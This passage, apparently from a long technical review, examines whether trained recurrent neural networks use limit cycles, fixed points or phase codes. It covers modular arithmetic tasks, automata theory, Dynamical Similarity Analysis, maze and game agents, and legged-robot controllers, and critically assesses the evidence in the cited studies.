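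However, the period was not exactly 10 steps. With a period of 10.05 steps, the clock would be off by about 0.3 steps after the 60 steps of a training sequence and by 0.9 steps after 180, so longer sequences require a more accurate period.

DelMastro and colleagues also followed the fixed points through training. At first, each symbol had one stable fixed point. The networks learned the rule for *b* quickly but did little better than chance on *a*. Activity near the fixed points then began to oscillate as it decayed, and the decay slowed. Eventually the largest eigenvalue at each fixed point passed 1 in magnitude, and sustained oscillations appeared.

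Across 15 training runs, accuracy on *a* passed 75% when this eigenvalue was, on average, close to 1. The timing supports the idea that the networks used the oscillation as their clock, but it is a correlation. A direct test would be to shift the oscillation's phase by half a day and check whether the network then applied the night rule during the day.

A related task also required timing, but unlike the first, it did not require a repeating clock. The rule depended on the time since the last *a* or *b*, with blank symbols in between. Networks trained on this task had stable fixed points instead of cycles. After each symbol, the state moved gradually towards one of two fixed points for the blank input, and its distance from that point served as a timer.

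### Does phase preserve the order of a sequence?

In an influential theory, John Lisman and colleagues proposed that the brain uses the phase of firing to remember the order of items. Neurons for the first item would fire early in each cycle of a slow brain rhythm, neurons for the second would fire a little later, and so on. Liebe, Niediek and colleagues tested this in people and in trained networks in *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory* (2025). They recorded 1,420 neurons in 16 patients with epilepsy, who saw four pictures in a row, waited about 2.5 seconds, and then picked out the matching sequence.

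During the wait, the phase at which a neuron fired depended on the position of its preferred picture in the sequence, as the theory predicts, but its average firing rate didn't. However, the order of the phases didn't follow the order of the pictures. Four items can follow one another around a cycle in six different orders, so chance would give the correct order in about 17% of neurons. Liebe and colleagues found it in about 15%, and the reverse order in 18%.

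The researchers also trained networks on a similar task, and these developed oscillations too, typically at 0.4 to 2 Hz. To compare them with the human recordings, the researchers added a training penalty that steered each network towards one of four frequencies between 1.5 and 3.73 Hz. Of 40 networks, 26 ended up within 0.5 Hz of their target, so the frequency was partly the researchers' choice. Phase again depended on an item's position, and for 72% of the units the phase order didn't match the item order.

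The networks suggested an explanation. When a unit's preferred item appeared, it reset the phase of that unit's oscillation, which then kept running through the delay. The unit's phase relative to a steady reference therefore depended on when the item had appeared. Items that start 400 ms apart, as in the human experiment, give these predictions at the four frequencies:

| Frequency | Cycles between items | Phases of items 1 to 4, in cycles | Order within a cycle |
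|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Hz | 0.60 | 0, 0.60, 0.20, 0.80 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 2.04 Hz | 0.82 | 0, 0.82, 0.63, 0.45 | 1, 4, 3, 2 |
| 2.75 Hz | 1.10 | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3.73 Hz | 1.49 | 0, 0.49, 0.98, 0.48 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |

The order is correct at 2.75 Hz only because the gap between items is slightly longer than one cycle. The order is reversed at 2.04 Hz.

This rule correctly predicted the phase order for 56% of 11,593 units, pooled from tests with eight different gaps between items. In the human recordings, it was right for 25% of 87 selective neurons, which was better than shuffled data but left most of the neurons unexplained. Unlike in the SET network, each item resets the units that respond to it and leaves the reference rhythm unchanged. A single phase for the whole network would not capture these differences between units.

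### Why automata need attractors and cycles

A theory behind Murray's comparison with an automaton appears in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995), which studies networks that exactly reproduce a finite-state machine's behaviour. Each machine state $q$ corresponds to a region $R_q$ of state space, the set of hidden states from which the network gives the same outputs as the machine does from $q$.

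Suppose that an input symbol $x$ is repeated. The machine may have a loop, where $x$ leaves it in the same state, or a cycle, where $x$ takes it through $m$ states and back to the first. If $F_x$ is the network's update with input $x$, a loop at $q$ requires

$$F_x(R_q) \subseteq R_q,$$

and a cycle through $q_1, \dots, q_m$ requires

$$F_x^m(R_{q_j}) \subseteq R_{q_j} \quad \text{for each } j.$$

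These conditions keep the state within the right regions, but they don't guarantee an attractor. A pure rotation, for example, maps a disc onto itself without attracting states to any point or orbit. In experiments with two and three recurrent units, however, Tiňo and colleagues found that loops appeared as attracting fixed points and cycles as attracting periodic orbits. Machine cycles of lengths 2 and 5 gave orbits of periods 2 and 5, respectively.

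Noise makes the requirement stricter. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, Casey (1996) proved that when small errors can disturb every step, a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mirror the smallest automaton that can do the same computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an online text on discrete-time recurrent neural networks, explains that the regions representing the automaton's states must then be closed, separate from one another, and more than isolated points or thin curves. Tiňo and colleagues add that, by Casey's proof, every loop in the automaton requires an attractor in the network.

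Casey also concluded that noisy networks can do only finite-state computations. The original proof had a technical error, which Casey repaired in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). Maass and Orponen similarly showed, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, that arbitrarily small noise reduces the computing power of a broad class of analog systems to that of finite automata.

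The theory explains why Murray's original guess was reasonable for the SET task. Blank steps separate the colours, and each blank counts as an input symbol. To keep a running total through any number of blanks, the automaton needs a loop at each of its three states, so the network needs three separate attractors. A single closed curve on which the phase can drift doesn't provide them, because even small noise can eventually carry the state from one total to another. Murray's network could work without them because its trials lasted only 50 steps.

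A cycle can still satisfy the theory by locking either to a reference or to the network's own time steps. The networks of Pals and colleagues lock to a reference, and both memories are attracting fixed points of the Poincaré map. A cycle locks to the time steps if, for example, the blank input gives an attracting 12-cycle. Three states that start four steps apart on it stay four steps apart, and each returns to its starting point after 12 steps. Sufficiently small noise can't move one state onto another. The automaton then tracks the time modulo 12 as well as the total. The rings in DelMastro's networks come close to this, but their period is only approximately 10, so their phase would still drift relative to the time steps over a long enough sequence.

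Researchers can also extract an automaton from a trained network. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with a separate automaton state for each input sequence, then merges the states of sequences that lead the network to the same hidden state. If the hidden state moves around a closed curve without ever repeating exactly, the automaton will keep growing unless the researcher treats nearby hidden states as equal.

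The result need not be the smallest automaton. In the time-of-day task, two rings with ten positions each give 20 states, but 15 would be enough, because at night both symbols lead to state 2 and the network doesn't need to remember which one came last. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) found a mismatch in the other direction. They looked for a simple function from a trained network's hidden states to the states of the smallest automaton for a language, but the one they found could identify only small groups of those states. By definition, any two states of the smallest automaton require different answers for some continuation of the input, so the network must either make mistakes on some strings or store the difference in a form that the simple function couldn't read.

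## Do networks trained on the same task develop the same dynamics?

Murray's SET network stored its running total as a phase on a cycle, but it is only one network. We can learn more about the task from this cycle if a second network, trained the same way from different random initial weights, also develops one.

### Shared fixed points across architectures

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the largest study in favour of shared dynamics, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They combined four architectures (an ordinary recurrent network, the GRU, the LSTM and another gated design) with two activation functions, three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, which gave 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the 3-bit flip-flop,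 sine-wave generation, and adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other.

The first comparison measured how similar the shapes of the networks' activity were. For each pair of networks, it kept the leading principal components of each network's activity and looked for linear maps that made the two sets correlate as strongly as possible. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. The measure was a poor guide to what the networks had learned, since trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks.

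They then compared the networks' fixed points. For the flip-flop task, they started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it went. The resulting tables of transition probabilities were very similar for all architectures. In the sine-wave task, the networks had the same kind of slightly unstable central fixed point that Sussillo and Barak had found. In the adding task, all architectures used an approximate line of fixed points, but the gated networks spread the sum over many directions, while the ordinary network used one.

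I think this is good evidence that architecture matters less than one might fear, but it has two weaknesses. The comparison required equal numbers of fixed points, so it excluded networks that didn't have the most common number. These were under 10% of the total, but they are the most likely to work differently. Also, a network that must output a sine wave needs some rhythm in its activity, so finding loops in all of them is little evidence about tasks that can be solved with or without loops.

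### Equal performance, different dynamics

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, started with a task that leaves almost everything open. A two-unit network follows

$$\dot x = -x + W\tanh(x), \qquad x(0) = (1, 0),$$

and must be at $(0,1)$ at time 10. They trained 10,000 of these networks, each with only four weights, and found three kinds of solution:

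- The network settles at a fixed point near the target. For instance, if the second column of $W$ is $(0, 1.313)$, the target is exactly a fixed point, because $1.313 \tanh(1) = 1$.
- The network has a limit cycle that passes near the target. A cycle through both points with a period of 8 would work, since the state would reach the target after one and a quarter turns.
- The state passes through the target at the right moment and then decays to zero.

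The training error depends only on the state at time 10, so it can't distinguish them.

Larger networks also developed different dynamics on the same task. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses, separated by 5 to 24 steps, and indicates which was larger. Some networks stored the size of the first pulse at slow points, with a different point for each size. Others, trained with the same settings, used limit cycles. Because the delay varied, the second pulse arrived at an unpredictable phase of the cycle, so phase alone couldn't have stored the size. Both kinds of network did well on the training trials, but with longer delays and larger pulses, the output of a cycling network began to oscillate.

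In another task, networks received two pulses and had to respond after the second, with a delay equal to the gap between them. One network had a limit cycle. Another used the same path through state space to time both the gap and the delay, and if the second pulse came too late, it responded before the pulse arrived.

Turner and colleagues classified all the networks by running each one for a long time and reducing its behaviour to a small graph of outputs and responses to inputs. Networks trained on the same task produced only a few different graphs. They think their results differ from those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues because they chose different tasks and tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs.

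### Ninety networks that add modulo 3

Murray returned to the SET problem in *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic*, with the digits 0, 1 and 2 instead of colours and with one-second trials. The correct output is +1 if the three digits add up to a multiple of 3, and −1 otherwise. Only the last three of the 50 time steps were scored in training. Earlier studies of phase codes had often used architectures or penalties that favour oscillations. Murray left these out but kept a weak penalty on firing rates.

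He trained 100-unit networks with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three time constants, three noise levels (0, 0.05 and 0.1) and five random seeds for each combination. That makes 90 networks, though the caption of the map that compares them gives 91. Some learned the phase code described in the previous section. Murray also describes four other solutions:

| Solution | Underlying dynamics | What happens when digits arrive |
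|---|---|---|
| Phase code | a limit cycle | each digit shifts the phase by a nearly constant amount, and trials end in three clusters |
| Hexagon | attracting fixed points in a hexagon | digits move the state from point to point in a clock-like order |
| Lattice | attracting fixed points in a grid | each digit moves the state by a roughly fixed distance and direction |
| Star | a fast oscillation that traces a star | trials end in nine clusters instead of three |
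| Line | attractors along a line | each digit shifts the state along the line |

The lattice works much as Murray had expected the SET network to work. The line is harder to explain. If each total from 0 to 6 has its own place along it, the output must be positive at 0, negative at 1 and 2, and positive again at 3. But a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily along a straight line. The firing rates must therefore bend away from the line, perhaps in directions that the PC plot leaves out.

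These results show that a cycle is one of several ways to do the task, but Murray doesn't count the networks of each type, so it's unclear how common cycles are. He chose the four alternatives for their clarity and mentions that there were others. The networks also differed in more than their random seeds, so some of the variety may come from the activation function, time constant or noise. Murray suggests that harder versions of the task, such as addition modulo 4 or 5, might allow fewer solutions, or might not produce phase codes at all.

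### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

To map these solutions, Murray used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*. In its original form, it works as follows:

1. Record each network's activity, and join every state to several earlier ones to make a longer list of numbers.
2. Reduce these lists to a smaller set of coordinates $v$, scaled to have equal variance.
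3. Find the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next list from the current one, $v(t+1) \approx A\,v(t)$.
4. For two networks, find the rotation or reflection $C$ that makes their matrices most alike:

$$d = \min_C \|A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1}\|_F.$$

The last symbol means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The earlier states are included because a nonlinear system rarely follows a linear rule in its own coordinates but can come close to one in a larger set of measurements. Murray then placed the networks on a two-dimensional map that preserved the distances between them as well as possible.

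The distance is easy to work out for two-dimensional matrices. Let $A_1$ turn the state by 30 degrees per step.

| $A_2$ | Distance from $A_1$ |
|---|---|
| turns by 30 degrees the other way | 0 |
| turns by 30 degrees and shrinks the state by 5% | 0.07 |
| turns by 60 degrees | 0.73 |

The first result makes sense because the direction of rotation on a PC plot is arbitrary. But in the other results, a lasting rotation is ten times closer to an oscillation that dies away than to a faster lasting rotation. So the distance between two networks, whether small or large, doesn't show if both have a limit cycle or only one does.

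DSA did well in its original tests. The DSA distances between 240 flip-flop networks with different architectures were close to zero, whereas a comparison of shapes separated the networks by architecture. DSA also distinguished three models of decision-making, one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single fixed point, even though the researchers had chosen inputs that made the models' average trajectories the same. That test used individual noisy trials, in which the noise shows how the system responds to small disturbances. Without noise or varied starting states, the data contain no information about the dynamics away from the recorded paths.

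Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, raise a more basic objection. Two systems $f$ and $g$ have the same dynamics if some relabelling of states $h$ satisfies $h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$. DSA instead allows any rotation of the fitted matrices. Some of these rotations don't correspond to a relabelling, and DSA misses any relabelling that doesn't correspond to a rotation. They tested this on the map $x' = kx(1-x)$ at ten values of $k$ between 2 and 4, making a copy of each system with its states relabelled by the nonlinear function $h(x) = x + \theta \sin \pi x$. DSA did not reliably recognise that each copy had the same dynamics as its original. Their own method, which searches over relabellings, did, but they had given it a family of candidates that included the right one.

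*InputDSA* points out that DSA may also classify two similar systems as different if they receive different inputs. Murray's networks received digits throughout the recorded trials, so their positions on the map may partly reflect how strongly each network responded to a digit.

Murray identified the five solutions by inspecting individual networks, so none of this undermines them. But I wouldn't use the map to count types of solution. Large comparisons are also slow. Ostrow and colleagues report 30 seconds to a few minutes per pair, so comparing all 4,005 pairs of 90 networks would take at least 33 hours. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a faster version.

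### Cycles that don't hold the memory

Counts do exist for a working-memory task. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks of 1,000 units to receive two noisy stimuli, each followed by a delay, and then report their sum. They stopped each network at the end of a delay and let it run on without input for ten times the length of a trial:

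| What the network did | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| stayed at a fixed point that stored the stimulus | 703 | 46% |
| drifted to a fixed point unrelated to the stimulus | 534 | 35% |
| approached a limit cycle | 182 | 12% |
| approached a fixed point or a limit cycle, depending on the stimulus | 105 | 7% |

The 182 networks that approached a limit cycle held the memory of the stimulus in their slow movement towards the cycle, and the memory faded as the state got closer. The cycle itself didn't store the memory, so it wasn't a phase code, though someone who found it through a long simulation could easily mistake it for one.

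The solutions also differed in how well they tolerated longer delays and noise. Networks with a fixed point for each memory still worked when the delay was five times longer, while networks that drifted to an unrelated fixed point began to lose the memory once the delay had more than doubled. Noise added to the first stimulus pushed the state into the wrong basin in networks with a fixed point for each memory, but the drifting and cycling networks still worked even when the noise variance was over ten times that of the stimulus.

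The initial weights influenced which solution appeared. Strong random feedback from the outputs to the network favoured stored fixed points, while weak feedback produced only the drifting and cycling solutions. The 12% therefore depends on the range of settings that Ghazizadeh and Ching tried and isn't a general rate at which memory networks develop limit cycles.

### Early training can create a cycle

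A network's earlier training can also affect its dynamics. Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025), in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, trained 128-unit networks on a task they also give to mice. The animal smells two odours in a row, each lasting either 2 seconds (short) or 5 seconds (long). It should respond after the second odour if the durations differ, and do nothing if both are short.

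Twelve networks were trained on the full task for 1,000 blocks of four trials. Another twelve were trained for the first 300 blocks on only the two trial types that require a response, short–long and long–short. This imitates shaping, in which researchers train mice in stages.

Limit cycles were prominent only in the networks with staged training. When the odour was off, their activity followed the cycle, which gave them the same timing signal for all trial types. When the odour was on, a fixed point pulled the state off the cycle. The other networks had one fixed point for odour on and another for odour off, at opposite ends of the first principal component. Their state drifted towards a response for as long as an odour lasted, so they often responded too early after a long first odour.

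An early training stage with only short–long trials gave no significant improvement over having no early stage. Starting with only long–short trials helped some networks, whose activity formed a ring, but many others failed to find a good solution. These networks all had the same early training, so their different outcomes came from their random starting weights and the noise during training.

Unlike the networks of Turner and colleagues, these groups didn't perform equally well. The networks with limit cycles did better, so the others are better seen as stuck with a worse solution than as having found an equally good one. Bowler and colleagues identified the cycles by running the networks for twice the length of a trial, so they could have mistaken a slowly decaying oscillation for a limit cycle.

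The experiments with mice support the broader account. Four mice that began with only short–long trials did worse on the full task after eight days than 16 that began with both types. Those four mostly licked after any long odour, as the poorly trained networks did. In recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in memory and timing, activity in the mice with the better training traced a more circular path on the first two principal components. This is weaker evidence, for the same reasons that apply to other loops on PC plots. The staged networks and the mice that knew the task well also both responded to a single 10-second odour, which the networks had never encountered.

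### What makes solutions more alike?

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues tried to measure what controls this variety. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, sine-wave generation, comparing two pulses, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each condition, they compared 50 networks by averaging the DSA distances between pairs, measuring how much the weights differed after the best reordering of units, and calculating how much the networks' errors varied when the trial or delay was twice as long as in training.

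| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | more alike | more varied | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | more varied | more varied |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity rather than using the random activity it started with. The result for network size holds when feature learning is kept constant. In ordinary training, larger networks tend to learn fewer new features, which can make their dynamics vary more from one network to another.

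The first row fits what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions. Huang and colleagues made tasks harder mainly by adding independent copies, for example going from a 3-bit to a 32-bit flip-flop. Lengthening the delay between two pulses, or asking for the size of their difference as well as its sign, had the same effect.

But you can't tell from an average distance how many kinds of solution there are. Fifty networks that all differ slightly could have the same average distance as a group in which most are identical and a few have a cycle. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct solutions to future work, and their measure of dynamics has the same problems as DSA. Their results can guide efforts to make networks more consistent, but can't be used to predict which solution the networks will share.

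*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that networks trained to respond after a delay use either slow points or limit cycles, depending on the learning rate and the task. Even adding a period after the response could change the mechanism. In a simplified model of memory, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) finds that keeping the weights small leads to rank-one connections, while keeping the activity small leads to high-rank connections that briefly amplify the stimulus and spread it over many directions. A plot of two principal components would show this spread poorly.

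Ordinary training may also miss solutions that would work. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalises new networks for resembling earlier ones, and obtains solutions without the usual fixed-point attractors or slow points. Ordinarily trained networks can therefore agree because the training method favours certain solutions, even when the task allows others.

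### From one network to the next

When a task requires periodic output, as sine-wave generation does, finding a limit cycle in one trained network is a good reason to expect one in others. It is a much weaker reason for memory and arithmetic tasks. If we pick one trained network at random and find a limit cycle, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of networks trained the same way have one. If we pick 20 at random and all have one, the bound rises to 86%. Even the 5% bound doesn't hold if the researcher chose the single network because its plot was unusually clear.

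*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* found several internal structures in networks trained on the same task with the same training loss, and recommends checking results across independent runs. Some features recurred, such as a largely separate population of units for the slowest rhythm. It would help if papers reported how many networks they trained, how many had a cycle by a direct test such as a Poincaré map, and what the networks without one did. Those numbers would apply only to the training setup used, because changing the learning rate, penalty, initial weights or early stage of training can change which solution appears.

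## What does a cycle mean in a network that acts in an environment?

In most of the studies so far, the experimenter chose the network's inputs. A network that steers a robot or plays a game partly determines its own inputs, because each action changes what it observes next. If its hidden state goes round a loop, we can't tell from the loop alone whether the network would keep cycling without the environment.

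### The joint state

Let $s$ be the state of the environment, such as the agent's position in a maze. The agent receives an observation $o(s)$ and chooses an action $a$, which depends on the observation and the hidden state. Then

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), o(s(t))), \qquad s(t+1) = G(s(t), a(t)),$$

where $G$ is the environment's own update rule. Neither $h$ nor $s$ determines its own next value, but the pair $(s, h)$ does, provided that nothing in the environment or the choice of action is random. This pair is the joint state. Beer, in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, argues more generally that the proper unit for explaining behaviour is the whole system of brain, body and environment.

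The joint state can oscillate even if the network has no recurrent connections. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained networks to push a mass to a target and stop it there. The network observed the position $x$ but not the velocity $v$. Early in training, it simply pushed with a force $\sigma x$, proportional to the position, and its recurrent connections hardly mattered. Without those connections, a linear version of the joint system is

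$$x' = x + v, \qquad v' = v + \sigma x,$$

with eigenvalues $1 \pm \sqrt{\sigma}$. A negative $\sigma$ pushes the mass back towards the target and makes the eigenvalues complex. With $\sigma = -0.01$, the mass swings back and forth about once every 63 steps, and each swing is 37% wider than the last. Training episodes lasted only 50 steps, so they would end before the first full swing.

If we held the position input constant, this network's hidden state would stay still. Because the hidden state depends on $x$ alone, it only moves back and forth along a line during the swings, and a PC plot wouldn't show a loop. To stabilise the mass, the network had to learn to estimate the velocity. Ger and Barak could follow the stages of learning in the eigenvalues of the joint system, but not in those of the network alone.

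Many agents learn in episodes. When the agent reaches its goal, the environment returns it to the start, so $s$ jumps while $h$ can continue from its previous value. Mathematicians call a system that combines ordinary updates with jumps a hybrid dynamical system. In a maze, the jump closes the cycle, since a route from start to goal doesn't lead back to the start.

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) uses this joint state for agents in mazes and describes a limit cycle as a path on which a state reappears. In a deterministic system, a reappearing state guarantees that the path repeats, but not that it attracts nearby paths.

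### Loops in mazes and video games

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Jin Li, Yue Wu and colleagues looked for cycles in a wide range of agents. Some agents had to navigate random 10 by 10 mazes, seeing only the 3 by 3 cells around them. Others played games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, and saw the screen as a small colour image.

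The team trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs, and Mamba networks, which are a newer design that also carries a hidden state. They trained some with PPO, which follows an estimated gradient of the reward, and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well.

Each agent attempted the same maze or level several times. After it reached the goal, it returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the route. In the mazes, the training procedure cleared the hidden state after a failed attempt. A successful agent explored at first and then repeated one route.

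The hidden states from these settled episodes formed closed loops when projected onto the leading principal components. Li and colleagues show examples from eight Procgen games, covering all three architectures and both training methods. The period of each loop matched the length of the episode. The loops also closed in the full state space, where the hidden states at the start and end of a cycle were only about $10^{-5}$ apart.

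The hidden state generally returned to its loop after a push, and also after a disturbance to the environment's state. The exceptions were *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where the hidden state made long excursions. Enemies or fish move independently of the player in these games, and Li and colleagues suggest that the agent rarely sees the same sequence twice, so its observations bring the hidden state back more slowly.

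They then measured finite-time Lyapunov exponents from pairs of 1,000-step runs that started almost identically. The exponents clustered below zero for trained GRUs in mazes and for trained GRUs and Mamba networks in the game *Jumper*, but were positive for untrained networks.

We would expect negative exponents from an attracting $k$-cycle, but they don't measure how much the agent's actions contribute to its stability. A tiny change to the hidden state usually won't change which button the agent presses. The perturbed and unperturbed runs then receive the same observations, so the exponent measures only how the network responds to a fixed sequence of inputs.

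The comparison with untrained networks is also weaker than it looks, because an untrained plain network with small enough random weights would have negative exponents too.

### How resets can set the rhythm

Li and colleagues explain the loops as the response of a contracting system to a "periodically kicked drive". Once the agent repeats its route, every episode gives it the same sequence of $T$ observations. Suppose that, whatever the observation, one update shrinks the distance between any two hidden states in some region to at most a fraction $\lambda < 1$ of its previous value, and never takes a state out of the region. Let $S$ be the map from the hidden state at the start of one episode to the hidden state at the start of the next. Then

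$$\|S(h_1) - S(h_2)\| \le \lambda^T \|h_1 - h_2\|.$$

The map $S$ therefore contracts too, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point in the region, assuming the region includes its boundary. If the network starts an episode in this state, it returns to it at the start of every later episode, so its path over each episode is a cycle. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and 20 steps per episode, any deviation from the cycle shrinks to at most 12% of its size in one episode and to about 0.003% in five.

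This argument is sound, but it assumes that the observations already repeat. It explains why a contracting network, trained or untrained, follows a repeating input, but not why the agent settles on one route.

Li and colleagues also tried to check the contraction by taking 50 consecutive hidden states from one trained GRU agent in a maze and calculating the Jacobian of the velocity at each, ignoring the inputs. Every eigenvalue had a negative real part, which is a criterion for contraction in continuous time. But the agent updates in discrete steps, so deviations can grow even when this criterion is met. The negative Lyapunov exponents are better evidence of contraction because they come from running the agents.

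### Cycles that reproduce their own inputs

A network can follow a loop under replayed observations while choosing actions that would have produced different observations. In the real environment, that loop would break. Li and colleagues call such loops "ghost orbits" and use the following procedure to remove them:

1. Record the observations and actions from one settled episode.
2. Draw 100,000 random hidden states.
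3. Starting from each, replay the observations over and over for 1,000 steps.
4. Run one more episode and discard any run whose hidden state doesn't return to where it began that episode.
5. Keep a loop only if the network would choose the recorded action at every step.

Most of the loops they found were ghost orbits, and the ones that passed formed small, separate clusters. In a deterministic environment, a loop that passes is a much stronger result than a closed curve on a PC plot. It is a real cycle of the joint system of network and environment, because the network's actions produce the observations that sustain it.

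They add that such loops exist in trained networks but not in random ones. Comparing with random networks is a weak control because the action test is so strict. A random sequence of moves matches a 20-step route, with four possible moves at each step, about once in $10^{12}$ attempts. Untrained networks would therefore fail this test even if they cycled as readily as trained ones.

The theorem allows only one loop in a contracting region for a given sequence of observations, so a network with many attracting loops must have several such regions. All 100,000 runs behind the ghost orbits received the same observations and differed only in their starting states. The network therefore kept some information about its starting state for at least 1,000 steps, and that information could not have come from the environment.

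### Similar routes, nearby cycles

Li and colleagues next asked whether agents use similar cycles for similar routes. To compare routes cell by cell, they turned each one into a map whose values are highest on the route and fall with distance from it. They represented each neural cycle by its centroid, the average of its hidden states. For each setting, they collected 20,000 routes with their cycles.

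Canonical correlation analysis finds a direction in each of two datasets so that the coordinates along them correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further pairs of directions. The correlations between routes and cycles stayed above 0.7 for ten pairs of directions. The distances between cycles also correlated with the distances between routes, at 0.95 for Mamba networks in mazes, 0.85 for Mamba networks in *Jumper* and 0.75 for GRUs in *Jumper*.

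As a control, the team generated 10,000 artificial cycles from random hidden states, adjusting each state so that the readout produced the same action as the real agent. With these cycles, the correlations fell rapidly after the first three pairs, so producing the same actions isn't enough to explain the match.

However, these artificial states had no dynamics and did not depend on observations. Similar routes often produce similar observations, and a contracting network that receives similar inputs will tend to have similar hidden states, whether or not it has learned anything. A better control would feed the same observations to an untrained network with weights small enough to make it contract. The centroid also discards the loop's shape and direction of travel, so the match reflects only where the cycles lie in state space, and a set of fixed points could match equally well.

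An intervention on GRU agents trained on mazes with evolution strategies gave more direct evidence that the agents use this part of the hidden state. An agent starting with an empty memory typically took about 250 steps to settle on the best route.

| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps to settle on the best route |
|---|---|
| empty memory | about 250 |
| copied from a settled cycle | about 50 |
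| copied, but with only the directions most correlated with routes intact and the rest randomised | about 50 |
| copied, but with those most correlated directions randomised | about 250 |

The last two rows are useful controls. The agent could lose most of its copied state without slowing down, but it lost the benefit when the route-related directions were randomised, so those directions evidently carry information about the route. But the experiment changed the hidden state only once, at the start of an episode, and a network that stored the route at a fixed point could give the same result. The experiment is therefore evidence that the hidden state stores the route, but not that it uses a cycle to do so.

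### How much of the rhythm comes from the network?

A very simple agent could pass most of these tests without any rhythm of its own. Suppose that it walks along a corridor of 12 cells, always moves right, and returns to the start after 12 steps. It observes 1 in the first half of the corridor and 0 in the second. Its two hidden units follow

$$h_1' = 0.8\,h_1 + 0.2\,o, \qquad h_2' = 0.5\,h_2 + 0.5\,o.$$

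The second unit responds faster than the first, so together they trace a closed loop in each episode. Like the leaky unit with a periodic input described earlier, they return to the loop after a push but come to rest if we hold the input constant. Their Lyapunov exponents are negative. The loop passes the action test because moving right always produces the same observations, but the agent never uses its memory to choose an action.

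Injecting hidden states showed that Li and colleagues' agents use their memory, but none of the experiments shows whether the agents also generate part of the rhythm. To test this, one could freeze the observation partway through a settled episode, or delay the return to the start by a few steps, and see whether the hidden state keeps moving around the cycle. It should keep moving if the network has a strong rhythm of its own, but stop until the observation changes if the network only follows its observations.

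The paper's main claim is about the joint system, where "limit cycle" reasonably describes what Li and colleagues found. They accept that resets allow a periodic rhythm, and that agents in non-episodic tasks may instead settle at fixed points or become chaotic. They didn't test such tasks, so their results don't show that recurrent agents in general develop limit cycles.

### Walking robots

Walking is rhythmic without any resets, but the rhythm can still come from outside the network. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and networks without memory to control Cassie, a two-legged robot. Both kinds of network received a clock signal as input, and both showed loops in the first two principal components of hidden activity, although networks without memory can't generate a rhythm by themselves. The LSTM's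 loop consisted of 28 separate clusters of points, matching the clock's cycle, and the team couldn't get a recurrent controller to walk on the real robot without the clock.

*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) studied LSTM controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. The controllers had no clock input, but their hidden and cell states still followed loops. When the researchers held every recurrent unit at the average value it had taken during walking, the robot slowed to 1.6 metres per second but kept walking. Sensory feedback from its body, passing through the rest of the network, was enough to sustain a gait.

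The recurrent state could still influence the rhythm. Pushing it along the loop in the first two principal components permanently shifted the timing of the gait, while the effect of an equal push across the loop died away. A limit cycle should respond this way when no outside clock sets its phase.

Rush, Heckman and colleagues came closer to testing the network alone in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind of robot. They set the network's sensory inputs to zero and searched for fixed points. Their more robust controller had two attractors with a saddle between them, all in the middle of the walking loop. From starting states near these points, activity spiralled into one of the attractors. The arrows they drew on the PC plane didn't show this rotation, because the state left the plane on its way.

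The result suggests that this controller's cycle needs input from the body, but setting the input to zero also set the commanded speed to zero, which is the command to stand still. Testing whether the network can produce a walking rhythm without changing feedback would require keeping the walking command on and holding the sensory inputs constant at values typical of walking.

### Searching for a lost smell

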